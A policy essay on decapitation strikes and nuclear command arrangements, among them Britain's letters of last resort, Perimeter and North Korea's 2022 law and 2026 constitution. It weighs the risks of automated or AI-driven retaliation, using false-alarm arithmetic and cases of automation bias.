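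The American scholars Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, whom Cho cites, want Seoul to stop threatening the Kim family's survival, so that a desperate leader is less likely to use a nuclear weapon. Cho replies that Kim may also have domestic reasons to attack, which would remain even if Seoul dropped the threat. The evidence cannot settle this, because neither Korea started a war in the six decades before the threats began, and neither has started one since. The threat has not persuaded Kim to disarm. *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula* (Bowers and Hiim 2024) reports that he celebrated the delivery of 250 nuclear-capable missile launchers in August 2024.

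The first-strike model can show when personal danger should make a leader careful. Suppose a leader counts their own death as a loss of 50 on top of the national loss of 100. If striking first brings a 30 percent chance that the enemy later kills them in revenge, the expected loss from striking first rises from 52 to 67. But waiting is also more dangerous, because an enemy first strike could kill the leader too. If the chance of that is 60 percent, the expected loss from an enemy first strike rises from 100 to 130, and the new threshold is 67 ÷ 130, or about 52 percent, the same as before. If the chance is only 10 percent, that loss is 105 and the threshold rises to 64 percent.

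Fear of being killed restrains leaders only if they think they are fairly safe as long as they do nothing. If they expect to die anyway, it may make them more desperate. Khamenei's death probably weakened this deterrence. Israel and the United States killed him in the opening strikes of a war they began, so other leaders may conclude that holding back would not save them.

Leaders show some signs of mutual restraint. Naftali Bennett, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2023 that Putin had promised him in 2022 not to kill Zelenskyy. But leaders can spare one another for reasons other than fear. In 1944 Britain abandoned a plan to assassinate Hitler because it judged that his strategic mistakes were helping the Allies, according to Open Magazine's *The Decapitation Doctrine*.

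### Revenge and the missing negotiator

Killing a leader invites revenge. Israel killed Mohammad Reza Zahedi, a senior Iranian general, in Damascus on 1 April 2024. Within two weeks, Iran launched hundreds of drones and missiles at Israel in its first direct attack on the country, even though Zahedi was not a head of state.

Trying to kill whoever ordered the strike takes longer but is harder to prevent. Killing a president does not destroy the president's intelligence service, and a handful of its surviving officers could spend years trying to retaliate with weapons that cost almost nothing. If stability depends on each side being able to strike back, cheap drones may strengthen deterrence between leaders a little.

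Trump's behaviour suggests that the threat of revenge is a weak deterrent. He knew that Iran wanted revenge on him for Soleimani's killing, and he joined the attack on Khamenei anyway. But this is only one case, and a president protected by the Secret Service may worry less than the leader of a poorer country. The threat deters an attacker even less if he expects to stay anonymous.

Before Khamenei's death, Michael DiCianna defended the killing of senior enemies in an article for CEPA, a Washington research centre. He argued that it makes security-obsessed regimes hunt for traitors at home when they might otherwise be projecting power abroad. He also conceded that it can bring terrible reprisals, as when the Nazis massacred Czechoslovak civilians after the assassination of Reinhard Heydrich in 1942. Both effects can occur at once, and a regime that is hunting for traitors while expecting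 another attack seems unlikely to show the calm judgement that crisis stability requires.

Another objection is that a dead leader cannot negotiate. Iran's experience supports this, and Bowers and Hiim point out that even living leaders have little reason to surrender if they expect the enemy to kill them. But the objection has not restrained attackers well. Landay and colleagues report that, before the strikes, the CIA had concluded that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guards could replace Khamenei, and the attack went ahead anyway. The objection should matter more to a government that wants a short, limited war and will soon need someone to negotiate with.

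### When killing the leader changes nothing

Wu (2026) argues in *When Decapitation No Longer Matters* that a pre-emptive strike makes sense only if it reduces retaliation, and that killing leaders does this only if the response needs someone's personal approval. If a state decides in advance how its forces will respond, and they can respond without further orders, killing the leader gains the attacker nothing. Wu calls this "decapitation irrelevance". It corresponds to the right-hand column of the first-strike table, where the threshold is 90 percent even with perfect decapitation.

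This is the strongest of the objections, because it does not depend on the attacker's patience or fear of revenge. Wu presents it as a theoretical argument and limits it to states that can retaliate seriously and whose procedures actually work without the leader. But Wu goes too far in claiming that striking other targets reduces retaliation only by influencing those who decide on it, because a destroyed launcher cannot fire, whoever is in charge. If a first strike halved the harm from retaliation by destroying weapons, the threshold of 94 percent would fall to 47, lower than the 52 percent for a country that depended on its leader but kept all its weapons. Arranging to retaliate without a leader removes the reason to kill the leader first, but it does not protect vulnerable missiles and bombers.

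The enemy also has to believe the arrangement will work. Iran announced its mosaic defence in 2005, and Israel and the United States killed its leaders anyway. The attackers may have doubted that the system would work, or may have wanted Khamenei dead whether or not Iran could still fire back.

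## How do states make sure they can retaliate if their leaders are killed?

To ensure that an attacker gains nothing by killing its leader, a state must make it possible for somebody else to order retaliation. But that person might also order it by mistake, or against the leader's wishes, when no attack has happened. The American political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never dilemma, because nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate leader orders their use and must never be used otherwise. Locks, codes and a rule that only one person can give the order help prevent unauthorized use. Preparing for a decapitation strike makes retaliation more reliable, usually by loosening those restraints.

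To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each person with launch authority has a 50% chance of surviving an enemy strike and a one in 1,000 chance of wrongly ordering a launch during a crisis.

| Who can order a launch | Chance that someone can still retaliate | Chance of a wrongful launch |
|---|---|---|
| One leader alone | 50% | 0.1% |
| Any one of five people | 97% | 0.5% |
| Any one of ten people | 99.9% | 1% |
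| Any two of five, acting together | 81% | 0.001% |

Adding the first four people nearly doubles the chance that the country can retaliate. Adding five more raises that chance by only three percentage points and doubles the danger. Requiring two people to agree seems to be an excellent tradeoff, but the figure of 0.001 percent assumes that people make mistakes independently. Five officers watching the same faulty radar could all make the same mistake.

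### Successors and flying command posts

The most cautious arrangement is a list of who takes over. Nobody on it has the leader's authority until the leader dies or cannot act, so the list creates few new opportunities for a wrongful launch. In the United States, one official in the line of succession stays away from events that bring the others together, such as the president's annual address to Congress.

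A successor still has to learn of the death, reach a secure link and prove their identity to the officers who receive the order. This proved hard for American officials after a gunman shot President Ronald Reagan on 30 March 1981. Vice President George Bush was on an aircraft over Texas. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters that he was in control at the White House, although two congressional leaders came ahead of him in the line of succession. FBI agents took Reagan's clothes as evidence, along with the card he needed to identify himself when giving a nuclear order. Officials took hours to resolve these problems, but would have had only minutes to respond to a missile attack.

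From February 1961 to July 1990, the US Air Force always had a command aircraft, known as Looking Glass, in the air with a general on board. From the late 1960s, its crew could launch land-based missiles by radio if the underground control posts stopped communicating. The E-6B aircraft does this job today. If the president is killed, the crew can order a launch only if someone on board has the authority to do so.

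### Britain's letters of last resort

Britain is small enough for a few warheads to kill the prime minister and every likely successor. So each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the country's four missile submarines. The letter stays on board in a safe inside another safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the government. The historian Peter Hennessy reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

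In the letters of last resort carried on Britain's nuclear-armed submarines, the prime minister can reportedly tell the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to use their own judgement or to put the submarine under an ally's command. Officials destroy the letters unopened when the prime minister leaves office, so nobody else learns what they said. An enemy therefore has to allow for retaliation even if the prime minister has privately ruled it out. That is a real possibility, since Denis Healey, who would have had to decide if Harold Wilson had been out of reach in the 1960s, said decades later that he would not have ordered retaliation.

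If a letter gives a clear instruction, the commander only has to judge whether Britain has been destroyed, but a letter that says "use your own judgement" leaves the whole decision to the commander. British crews need no code from London to fire, so the safeguard against a rogue launch is that several officers must act together. The main protection against a mistake is that the commander can wait for days and keep listening for a signal, as long as no enemy can find the submarine.

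### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

In 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower approved pre-delegation, which gave senior American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies. Detailed instructions followed in 1959. Commanders could retaliate for a nuclear attack if they had no time or no way to reach the president, and they could also use nuclear weapons to defend the country against enemy bombers. Declassified records show that Eisenhower disliked putting any of this in writing and worried that a lower-ranking officer might do something foolish.

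In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned John F. Kennedy that a commander who faced a large Soviet military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war on his own initiative. Kennedy kept the instructions that gave commanders this authority. But in 1962 he ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that an officer without the code could not arm them. If a government uses such locks, commanders with pre-delegated authority also need the codes to be able to retaliate.

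Until 1968, American plans contained a rule similar to the one that newspapers attributed to North Korea in 2026. According to documents obtained by the National Security Archive, if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, commanders were to carry out a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China. The rule applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and even if China was not involved. In October 1968, Lyndon Johnson approved changes that allowed a limited response, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. The old rule could have done little to deter anyone, because the public learned of it only decades later, but it could still have turned a small war into a large nuclear war.

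### Perimeter

Perimeter is a Soviet system for getting a launch order out when nobody in Moscow is left to send one. Work on it began in 1974 and it went on duty in January 1985, just over a year after the first Pershing II missiles reached West Germany. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, made it widely known in the West in 1993. The fullest accounts come from Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on it, and from David Hoffman, an American journalist who interviewed several insiders for his book *The Dead Hand* (2009). They describe roughly this sequence:

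1. In a crisis, the leadership or the General Staff switches the system on. In peacetime it is dormant.
2. Sensors that measure light, radiation, ground shocks and air pressure look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detect explosions, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If these still work, it does nothing, since people who can decide are presumably alive.
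4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. The officers fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the missiles that have survived.

There is good evidence that the Soviet Perimeter system exists and that its command rockets worked. In a test in November 1984, a signal from a command rocket launched a real missile. Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service. The United States also had command rockets from 1963 to 1991, but did not connect them to sensors.

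People disagree about whether the fourth step needs a human being. Yarynich and Hoffman say it does, and Hoffman reports that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Other insiders disagreed when an American contractor interviewed them in the early 1990s. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former general in the missile forces, described a system in which sensors would trigger the launch. Viktor Surikov, who had worked on missile design, said his colleagues had designed an automatic system but the military turned it down. They may have been talking about different designs or different years. A system with a human crew seems more likely, because that account comes from the person who knew the system best and fits what Surikov remembered. But nobody outside Russia can check how Perimeter works now.

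A crew matters because it can refuse to launch. The officers in the bunker would know that their country had suffered a nuclear attack and that launching could not save anyone. But they would also have trained for years to follow a checklist, and with their superiors dead, they would have no one to ask.

Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an uncertain warning of incoming missiles could switch it on and wait, rather than launching at once for fear of dying first. This would relieve the pressure to fire on warning, a pressure that worried Steinbruner. But Perimeter would do nothing to discourage an American first strike, because Moscow kept the system secret.

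As Yarynich and Hoffman describe it, Perimeter would also not react if a cheap drone killed the Russian president, because its sensors would detect no nuclear explosion. Russia would have to rely on a successor to order any retaliation.

### The plans that Kim Jong Un has to answer

South Korea's three-part strategy combines missile defence with two plans that threaten Kim directly. Kill Chain is the plan to destroy his missiles before they fire, and Korea Massive Punishment and Retaliation is the plan to kill the leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons. Seoul announced the retaliation plan in September 2016, after the North's fifth nuclear test, and the army set up a special forces brigade for it in 2017. The army has since received the Hyunmoo-5, a ballistic missile with a warhead of about eight tonnes for destroying deep bunkers.

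These plans have outlasted changes of government. President Lee Jae Myung has tried to improve relations, and in August 2026 Trump ordered a large cut in the two allies' annual exercise. But Seoul kept building up its forces, as Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, pointed out in a statement reported by the Institute for the Study of War. *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, an article on 38 North, the Stimson Center's website about North Korea, argues that South Korea should add a fourth part that uses AI and swarms of autonomous drones to find mobile launchers.

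The same article puts the North's arsenal at 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026, with the capacity to make 7 to 18 more a year. More warheads do not ensure retaliation after Kim's death if only he can order their use. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) suggests that Pyongyang may now see this arrangement as a critical weakness, because one precise strike could stop it from launching any nuclear attack. Spreading missiles over remote areas makes them harder to destroy but easier to cut off from the capital.

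If Kim let others launch his nuclear missiles, he would weaken only part of South Korea's threat against him. South Korea would lose much of its reason to kill him before a war, because others could still launch the missiles. But massive retaliation is meant to punish Kim for using nuclear weapons, and it would still do that even if someone else could order the launch.

### The law of September 2022

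North Korea's parliament passed a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022, according to IFANS's *DPRK's Law on the Nuclear Forces Policy*, a paper from the research institute of South Korea's foreign ministry. The law replaced one from 2013, under which the North would use nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack by a nuclear state. The new law permits nuclear use in many more situations, including when an attack on important strategic targets is "judged to be on the horizon" (Davenport 2022, *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*). CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* interprets this as an attempt to deter operations against the leadership in particular.

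Under the law, Kim alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons. But if an attack endangers the command and control system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following a plan made in advance. We Are The Mighty, an American military website, quotes more of the passage, which lists the place the attack came from "and the command" among the targets. The North is therefore threatening the people who order a decapitation strike as well as the forces that carry it out.

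The condition in this sentence differs from the usual summary, "if Kim is killed". An attack only has to endanger the command system, so the condition could be met even if Kim were unharmed. The law also does not require the attack to be nuclear. On a literal reading, a few drones exploding at a command post would be enough, whereas Perimeter's sensors would not respond to them. But the attack must come from hostile forces, so the law would not call for a strike if Kim died of a heart attack.

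"Automatically" probably does not mean that a machine decides. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) acknowledges that the wording sounds like Perimeter, but notes that the law also creates a command organisation, appointed by Kim, to help him make decisions and carry them out. The article expects the survivors to carry out an order that Kim prepared beforehand, without reviewing it, and to fire available weapons from chosen sites at chosen targets. *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, published by APLN, a network of Asia-Pacific policy figures, also expects the organisation's role to be nominal.

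The same 38 North article compares five ways in which Kim could make sure that his weapons work without him:

| Model | What Kim does | Main drawback for him |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Prepares an order for officers to carry out if he is cut off | Everything depends on him, so enemies still have a strong reason to target him |
| Devolution | Names successors with launch authority | An heir may become a rival, or may choose not to retaliate |
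| Delegation | Orders nuclear use himself and leaves the details to officers | He may give the order too late, or too early |
| Pre-delegation | Gives the military conditional authority in advance | Officers who know little of the wider situation may launch wrongly |
| Hybrid | Pre-delegates short-range weapons and keeps the long-range ones | The risk remains, but in fewer units |

According to the article, the 2022 law is closest to the automatic model. That model suits a ruler who trusts nobody, but it can deliver only one large, planned strike, so it is no use for limited strikes or for ending a war. If Kim doubts that the prepared order would get through in wartime, he may also feel he has to use his weapons early or lose them.

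### What the 2026 constitution added

On 6 May 2026, South Korea's Ministry of Unification released the text of a revised North Korean constitution. Within days, *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* (2026), an agency report in the Pakistani newspaper The News, said the constitution now required the military to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. Sinkewicz, writing for Fox News, and bne IntelliNews' *North Korea changes constitution to trigger nuclear strike* reported much the same.

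These reports mixed up the constitution with the 2022 nuclear law. The words "automatically and immediately" come from the law, and Davenport had quoted them more than three years earlier. The headline of Bulin's Ukrainian article, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, for example, places the strike in the constitution, but the text attributes the phrase to the law.

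The new nuclear wording in North Korea's constitution is in Article 89. In the translation in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*, the article gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, and says he "may delegate authority" over their use to the organisation that runs them. Nothing in that translation mentions Kim's death or makes a strike automatic. Articles 102 and 103 are missing from it, but they fall between the rules on parliamentary votes and the description of the State Affairs Commission, an odd place for an order to retaliate automatically.

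In the Institute for the Study of War's side-by-side comparison of the old and new articles, the chairman "may" delegate this authority, although the institute writes at one point that he "should". The difference matters because an instruction to delegate would commit Kim to sharing control, while an option lets him decide whether and when to share it.

North Korea posted its revised constitution on an official website in November, and the text confirmed the changes already reported, according to Reddy (2026) in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*. Seoul had therefore not misrepresented the document. It had been reasonable to wonder whether it had, because the constitution had been offline since March 2024, according to Cole (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

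The sentence on delegation may predate the events that many reports linked it to. American forces seized Maduro in January, Israel killed Khamenei on 28 February, and North Korea's parliament amended the constitution on 23 March. Pyongyang surely noticed what happened to both leaders. But the text that Seoul released combines three rounds of amendments made since September 2023, according to *Consolidating Kim's Rule* (Oh, 2026). Unless an earlier version appears, outsiders cannot tell whether North Korea added the sentence in March 2026 or while Khamenei was still alive.

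### An old plan or a new step?

38 North's *Quick Take* on the constitution says it is "highly probable" that Article 89 changes nothing in practice. It argues that North Korea has most likely had plans for years to transfer launch authority in a war or after a decapitation strike, and that Article 89 only makes those plans public. On this view, Kim is reminding enemies and his own officials that killing him would not prevent a nuclear counterstrike.

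The Institute for the Study of War says North Korea had never before mentioned delegation in connection with nuclear command, and thinks Pyongyang may be moving towards a less centralised system that suits its scattered launchers. In June it said it was unclear whether Kim was willing to delegate in practice, but in August it described the North as adopting a structure with more delegation.

The published wording better supports the Institute for the Study of War. 38 North's *Quick Take* says that the 2022 law already provided for delegated authority, but 38 North's 2022 analysis found nothing in that law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The constitution allows Kim to let the command organisation act, whereas the law describes it as assisting him.

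38 North's guess about the actual plans seems more plausible. Kim has faced open threats to his life since at least 2016, and it would be strange if he had made no secret arrangements before 2026. But neither side has seen any such plans. Article 89 is also at odds with the rest of the document, which concentrates power in Kim's hands. Oh lists new rights to veto laws and to force members of parliament to resign, and parliament can no longer recall him. Having just taken these powers, Kim may want the option to delegate mainly as a threat.

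If Kim has to delegate under Article 89 before anyone else can act, a surprise attack like the one on Khamenei might kill him first. North Korea would then have to rely on the automatic strike in the 2022 law or on a delegation that Kim had signed in secret. The automatic strike therefore complements Article 89, which is useful in a slow crisis, when Kim has time to hand over authority.

### Accidents and mutinies

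These arrangements can fail if people launch because they are mistaken about what has happened, launch without authority, or refuse orders to launch.

| Arrangement | Who acts if the leader is dead | Likeliest mistake | Likeliest disobedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of succession | The next official | Two people both believe they are in charge | None by officers, but the successor may decide not to retaliate |
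| Letters of last resort | A submarine commander | Taking a loss of contact for the end of Britain | A crew ignores the letter or fires without one |
| Eisenhower's pre-delegation | Senior commanders | Treating a limited attack as an all-out one | One commander starts a nuclear war |
| Perimeter, with a crew | Duty officers in a bunker | Believing false sensor readings when the links have also failed | The crew refuses to launch |
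| North Korea's 2022 law | Officers with a prepared order | Taking a breakdown in communications for an attack | Officers refuse, to save themselves |
| Article 89 | A body that Kim appoints | Launching on poor information after Kim has delegated too early | Members use their new power against Kim |

Perimeter was probably safer against accidents than Eisenhower's instructions, despite having the most frightening reputation. It could launch wrongly only if someone had switched it on, its sensors wrongly detected nuclear explosions, its links to Moscow failed, and its crew went along with the launch. An American commander in 1960 needed only to be out of contact and mistakenly convinced that a nuclear attack had begun.

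North Korea's 2022 law has fewer safeguards, at least on paper. Its published text does not require a nuclear explosion or specify who judges whether the command system is in danger. Critics cited by bne IntelliNews fear that a cyberattack, a conventional strike or a technical fault could cut communications and bring the country closer to a launch. Outsiders also find it hard to tell whether Kim is alive. False rumours about his condition spread again in 2026, and Hill (2026) discussed them with a North Korean escapee in *Hyunseung Lee on Kim Jong Un death rumors and North Korea’s succession*. A rumour alone should not satisfy the law, which also requires an attack. But during a war, an officer who had lost contact with Pyongyang and heard that Kim was dead might believe that both conditions had been met.

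Kim can reduce this danger by storing warheads and missiles separately, under different commanders, as 38 North suggested in 2022. Officers who misread the situation would then have nothing ready to fire. In a crisis, however, when mistakes are most likely, he would have to bring the warheads and missiles together to make the threat of immediate retaliation credible.

Kim has particular reason to fear mutiny. He has replaced his senior military leaders much more often than his father or grandfather did, which suggests that he does not trust them. Officers who could launch nuclear weapons without him would be hard to dismiss and dangerous in a coup. An American president or British prime minister who delegates launch authority runs little risk of losing office as a result.

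The more realistic problem, though, may be that officers would refuse to launch. The United States has said that any North Korean nuclear attack would mean the end of the regime. If Kim were dead, the officers holding his last order would know that carrying it out would probably get them and their families killed, while ignoring it might let them survive and bargain. 38 North raised this doubt about a successor, but it applies equally to the officers. A prepared order and the word "automatically" may be meant to leave them less room for second thoughts, but they could still refuse as long as the launch depends on people.

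## Would automated retaliation protect leaders or start a war by mistake?

Automated retaliation means a system that orders or launches a counterstrike when certain conditions arise, without a new human decision. It appeals to a government that fears decapitation because it removes the risk that an officer will refuse to carry out a dead leader's orders. An enemy could no longer hope that nobody would be left to give the order, or that the survivors would be too afraid to give it. But the system would also launch if an accident produced the same conditions.

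### An American "dead hand"

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), by two American deterrence specialists, is the best-known recent case for automation. Lowther and McGiffin worried that the United States would have too little time to detect an attack, choose a response and send the order before the weapons arrived. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the country. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might hit six minutes after launch. They suggested that the president could approve responses in advance and leave artificial intelligence to detect an attack, select the matching response and order it.

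Such a system would go further than Perimeter, which acts only after nuclear explosions and, by most accounts, leaves the launch to a crew. The American system would assess an attack still on its way and select the response itself.

Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up Lowther and McGiffin's proposal as giving AI "control over the launch button". Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics were attacking a straw man, because AI was only one of four options. The others were to build forces that could absorb a first strike, to attack first on intelligence warning, or to place American missiles so close to an adversary that it had equally little time to react and might prefer to negotiate. He also objected that people expect perfection from a machine but not from humans, who make mistakes under stress.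 He argued that layers of safeguards have prevented nuclear disaster so far and that an AI system would need them too. In 2024, Lowther and McGiffin wrote that America needed a dead hand more than ever.

O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had changed much less than supporters of automated retaliation claimed. Over a long distance, a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are hard to detect, but they have been a danger since the Cold War. O'Brien preferred cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts, British-style letters of instruction for submarine commanders, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air.

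O'Brien has the better argument when the danger is to leaders. Speed matters most for weapons that a first strike would destroy, such as missiles in silos and bombers on runways. A submarine at sea can retaliate a day later. A cheap drone that kills a president leaves the country's missiles intact, so a successor can usually take hours to find out what happened. The exception is a drone attack that begins a much larger strike.

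Automation makes more sense for a country with a few exposed weapons and one person who can order their use. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicted that states unsure of their ability to retaliate would be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. It added that a regime afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted people could control them. Both descriptions fit North Korea much better than the United States.

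Horowitz and colleagues treated only some automation as dangerous. Software can process warnings faster, which gives leaders more time to think, and carry an order over damaged communications. Neither use requires a machine to decide on war. The danger grows when operators do not understand a system, or when it acts too quickly for anyone to correct a mistake. Software that follows fixed rules also works poorly in situations its designers did not foresee, and nobody has data from real nuclear wars to train a more flexible system on.

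### Does a machine make the threat more believable?

Automation might help even a country with plenty of time, by making its threats more credible. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Schelling pointed out that a driver can win by visibly throwing the steering wheel out of the window. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine does something similar, because the machine would launch even though a nuclear war would be ruinous.

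*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read a version in which he explicitly threatened a nuclear launch if NATO did so. In one form, Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically. Members of the public saw one form, and members of Parliament saw both.

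The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the threat that Putin controlled.

| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | 12 points higher | 13 points higher | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defiance, against 11% |
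| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No significant difference (0.6 points) | No significant difference (1.6 points) | 9 points fewer supported defiance |

In the first experiment, participants were told outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The later two experiments did not include this statement, which made the difference between the threats less stark.

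The politicians are the more relevant group, and their answers only weakly support automation. They were slightly more inclined to back down when the threat was automated, although they did not think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought an automated threat would be easier to cite when explaining a retreat to voters. The difference was only 0.18 on a seven-point scale among 117 participants, so it may not appear in a larger study.

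Most of the gain in credibility among politicians came from making the threat explicit, so a leader could get most of it without automating retaliation. On average, the politicians put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent after the explicit threat under Putin's control, and 39.1 percent after the automated one.

The experiment's design also favored automation, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on, which a real enemy might doubt. And Putin was using the threat to protect a conquest, whereas a dead hand would retaliate for an attack on the country itself. Most people already find such retaliation believable, so automating it would add less credibility.

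### Ten mistakes for every real attack

Any gain in deterrence has to outweigh the risk of a false trigger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a real decapitation strike has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The system detects 99 percent of such strikes, and each year it has a 1 in 100 chance of triggering when none has happened. Over 1,000 years it would correctly detect about one attack and launch by mistake about ten times. The share of false activations is:

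0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.00099) ≈ 91 percent

Real decapitation strikes are so rare that a low rate of false alarms would still trigger more launches than real attacks would. Even a system that is 99 percent accurate at spotting attacks would be wrong nine times out of ten when it fired.

| Change to the system | False activations in 1,000 years | Correct activations in 1,000 years | Share that are false |
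|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.99 | 91% |
| It detects every real attack | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| A person stops half of the false activations | 5 | 0.99 | 83% |
| A person stops nine in ten | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| False triggers fall to 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9% |

Better detection hardly reduces the risk of starting a war by mistake. A careful human check reduces it a great deal, but only if the person checking is willing to overrule the machine. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, did so in September 1983. Horowitz and colleagues recount that a satellite warning system reported five American missiles with the "highest" confidence, while a siren sounded and a red screen flashed the word "launch". Petrov put the odds of a real attack at about even and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He was right, but another officer might have believed the warning.

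At the same rates, even a machine that deterred every decapitation attack would prevent one attack in 1,000 years and start ten wars. To prevent more harm than it caused, it would need a false-trigger rate far below 1 in 1,000 a year. No government could establish such a low rate by testing, because that would require thousands of years of experience in realistic conditions.

A government can reduce the risk of an accidental launch by switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviet Union reportedly planned to do with Perimeter. Suppose that one year in twenty brings a crisis and that real strikes happen only in those years. The chance of a real strike in a crisis year is then 1 in 50. If the chance of a false trigger stays at 1 in 100 for each year the system is on, only about a third of triggers are false, and the average chance of an accidental launch falls to 1 in 2,000 a year.

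But a crisis also brings more jamming, more alerts and perhaps real explosions. If those made false triggers five times as likely, 72 percent of activations would be false. The chance of an accidental launch would be 1 in 400 a year, much lower than with a system that is always on but still higher than the chance of a real decapitation strike.

### What would the machine look for?

Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, which are hard to mistake for anything else. A decapitation strike with small drones produces an ordinary explosion and perhaps a loss of contact with the leader, both of which happen for many other reasons.

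An explosion near a leader could come from a crashed aircraft, a lone attacker, or guards shooting something down. In Caracas in 2018, some firefighters blamed the blast on gas. Communications fail because of power cuts, software faults and cyberattacks, and guards who jam an incoming drone could interrupt the leader's radio links. A leader may also go silent on purpose, as Ali Khamenei reportedly did in June 2025. A system that treated silence as proof of death might have retaliated while he was alive in a bunker.

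Designers could require two signs before the system retaliates, such as an explosion and a loss of contact. This safeguard is limited because one accident can cause both. A gas explosion in a government building could easily destroy its communications room.

An automated system would also have to identify the attacker, and small drones are much harder to trace than missiles. Suppose it identifies the right country 70 percent of the time when a decapitation strike is real. With the earlier numbers, the system would activate about 11 times in 1,000 years, but an average of only 0.69 of those activations, or 6 percent, would be responses to a real attack aimed at the right country.

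The system could wait for investigators to examine the wreckage, but that might take weeks, and by then it would have no advantage over a successor who can read the same report. If it does not wait, a militia or a third country could use a few drones to provoke a nuclear launch against someone else. O'Brien also warns that an adversary has good reason to feed the sensors false data before a crisis, and that fighting then damages the sensors and networks the system would depend on. He notes that a computer can beat the world's best players at the board game Go, but the positions of the pieces on a Go board are never in doubt.

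A government can avoid most of these mistakes by limiting the trigger to nuclear explosions. But the system would then offer no protection against the attack that cheap drones make easier.

### Air defence and conventional counterattack

The case for automation is much stronger in air defence. When several small drones arrive from nearby, a person may not have time to approve each shot. Since the 1980s, many warships have carried the Phalanx, a gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself. If such a gun fires at nothing, it usually only wastes ammunition. It also shoots only at what comes close, which limits the damage from a mistake.

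Human operators do not always prevent mistakes in air defence, which can still kill many people. In the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the crews had the final say over firing but trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question", a habit called automation bias.

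People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Requiring human approval for every shot would not have prevented either disaster, because humans approved both.

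An automated conventional counterattack would send missiles or drones at a presumed enemy as soon as the leader was killed. A false trigger would kill people in another country, whose government might fire back before anyone could explain the mistake. In June 2026, a single Iranian drone that hit a cargo ship started an exchange of strikes. Against a nuclear power, an automatic salvo might also hit bombers or warning radars and look like the start of a first strike.

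Survivors could call off an automated conventional counterattack after the first salvo, whereas nobody can recall a nuclear missile. But conventional retaliation also needs automation less than nuclear retaliation does. Iran kept firing for weeks after losing its leaders because people had instructions and weapons. A country would lose few conventional forces if someone took an hour to think before retaliating.

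Software is also speeding up conventional attacks that people still order. In the war with Iran, American commanders reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to identify targets, to get information in minutes instead of hours or days. Kahn and colleagues also report that an Army corps using Maven needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The faster process leaves commanders less time to doubt the information.

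### When AI only advises

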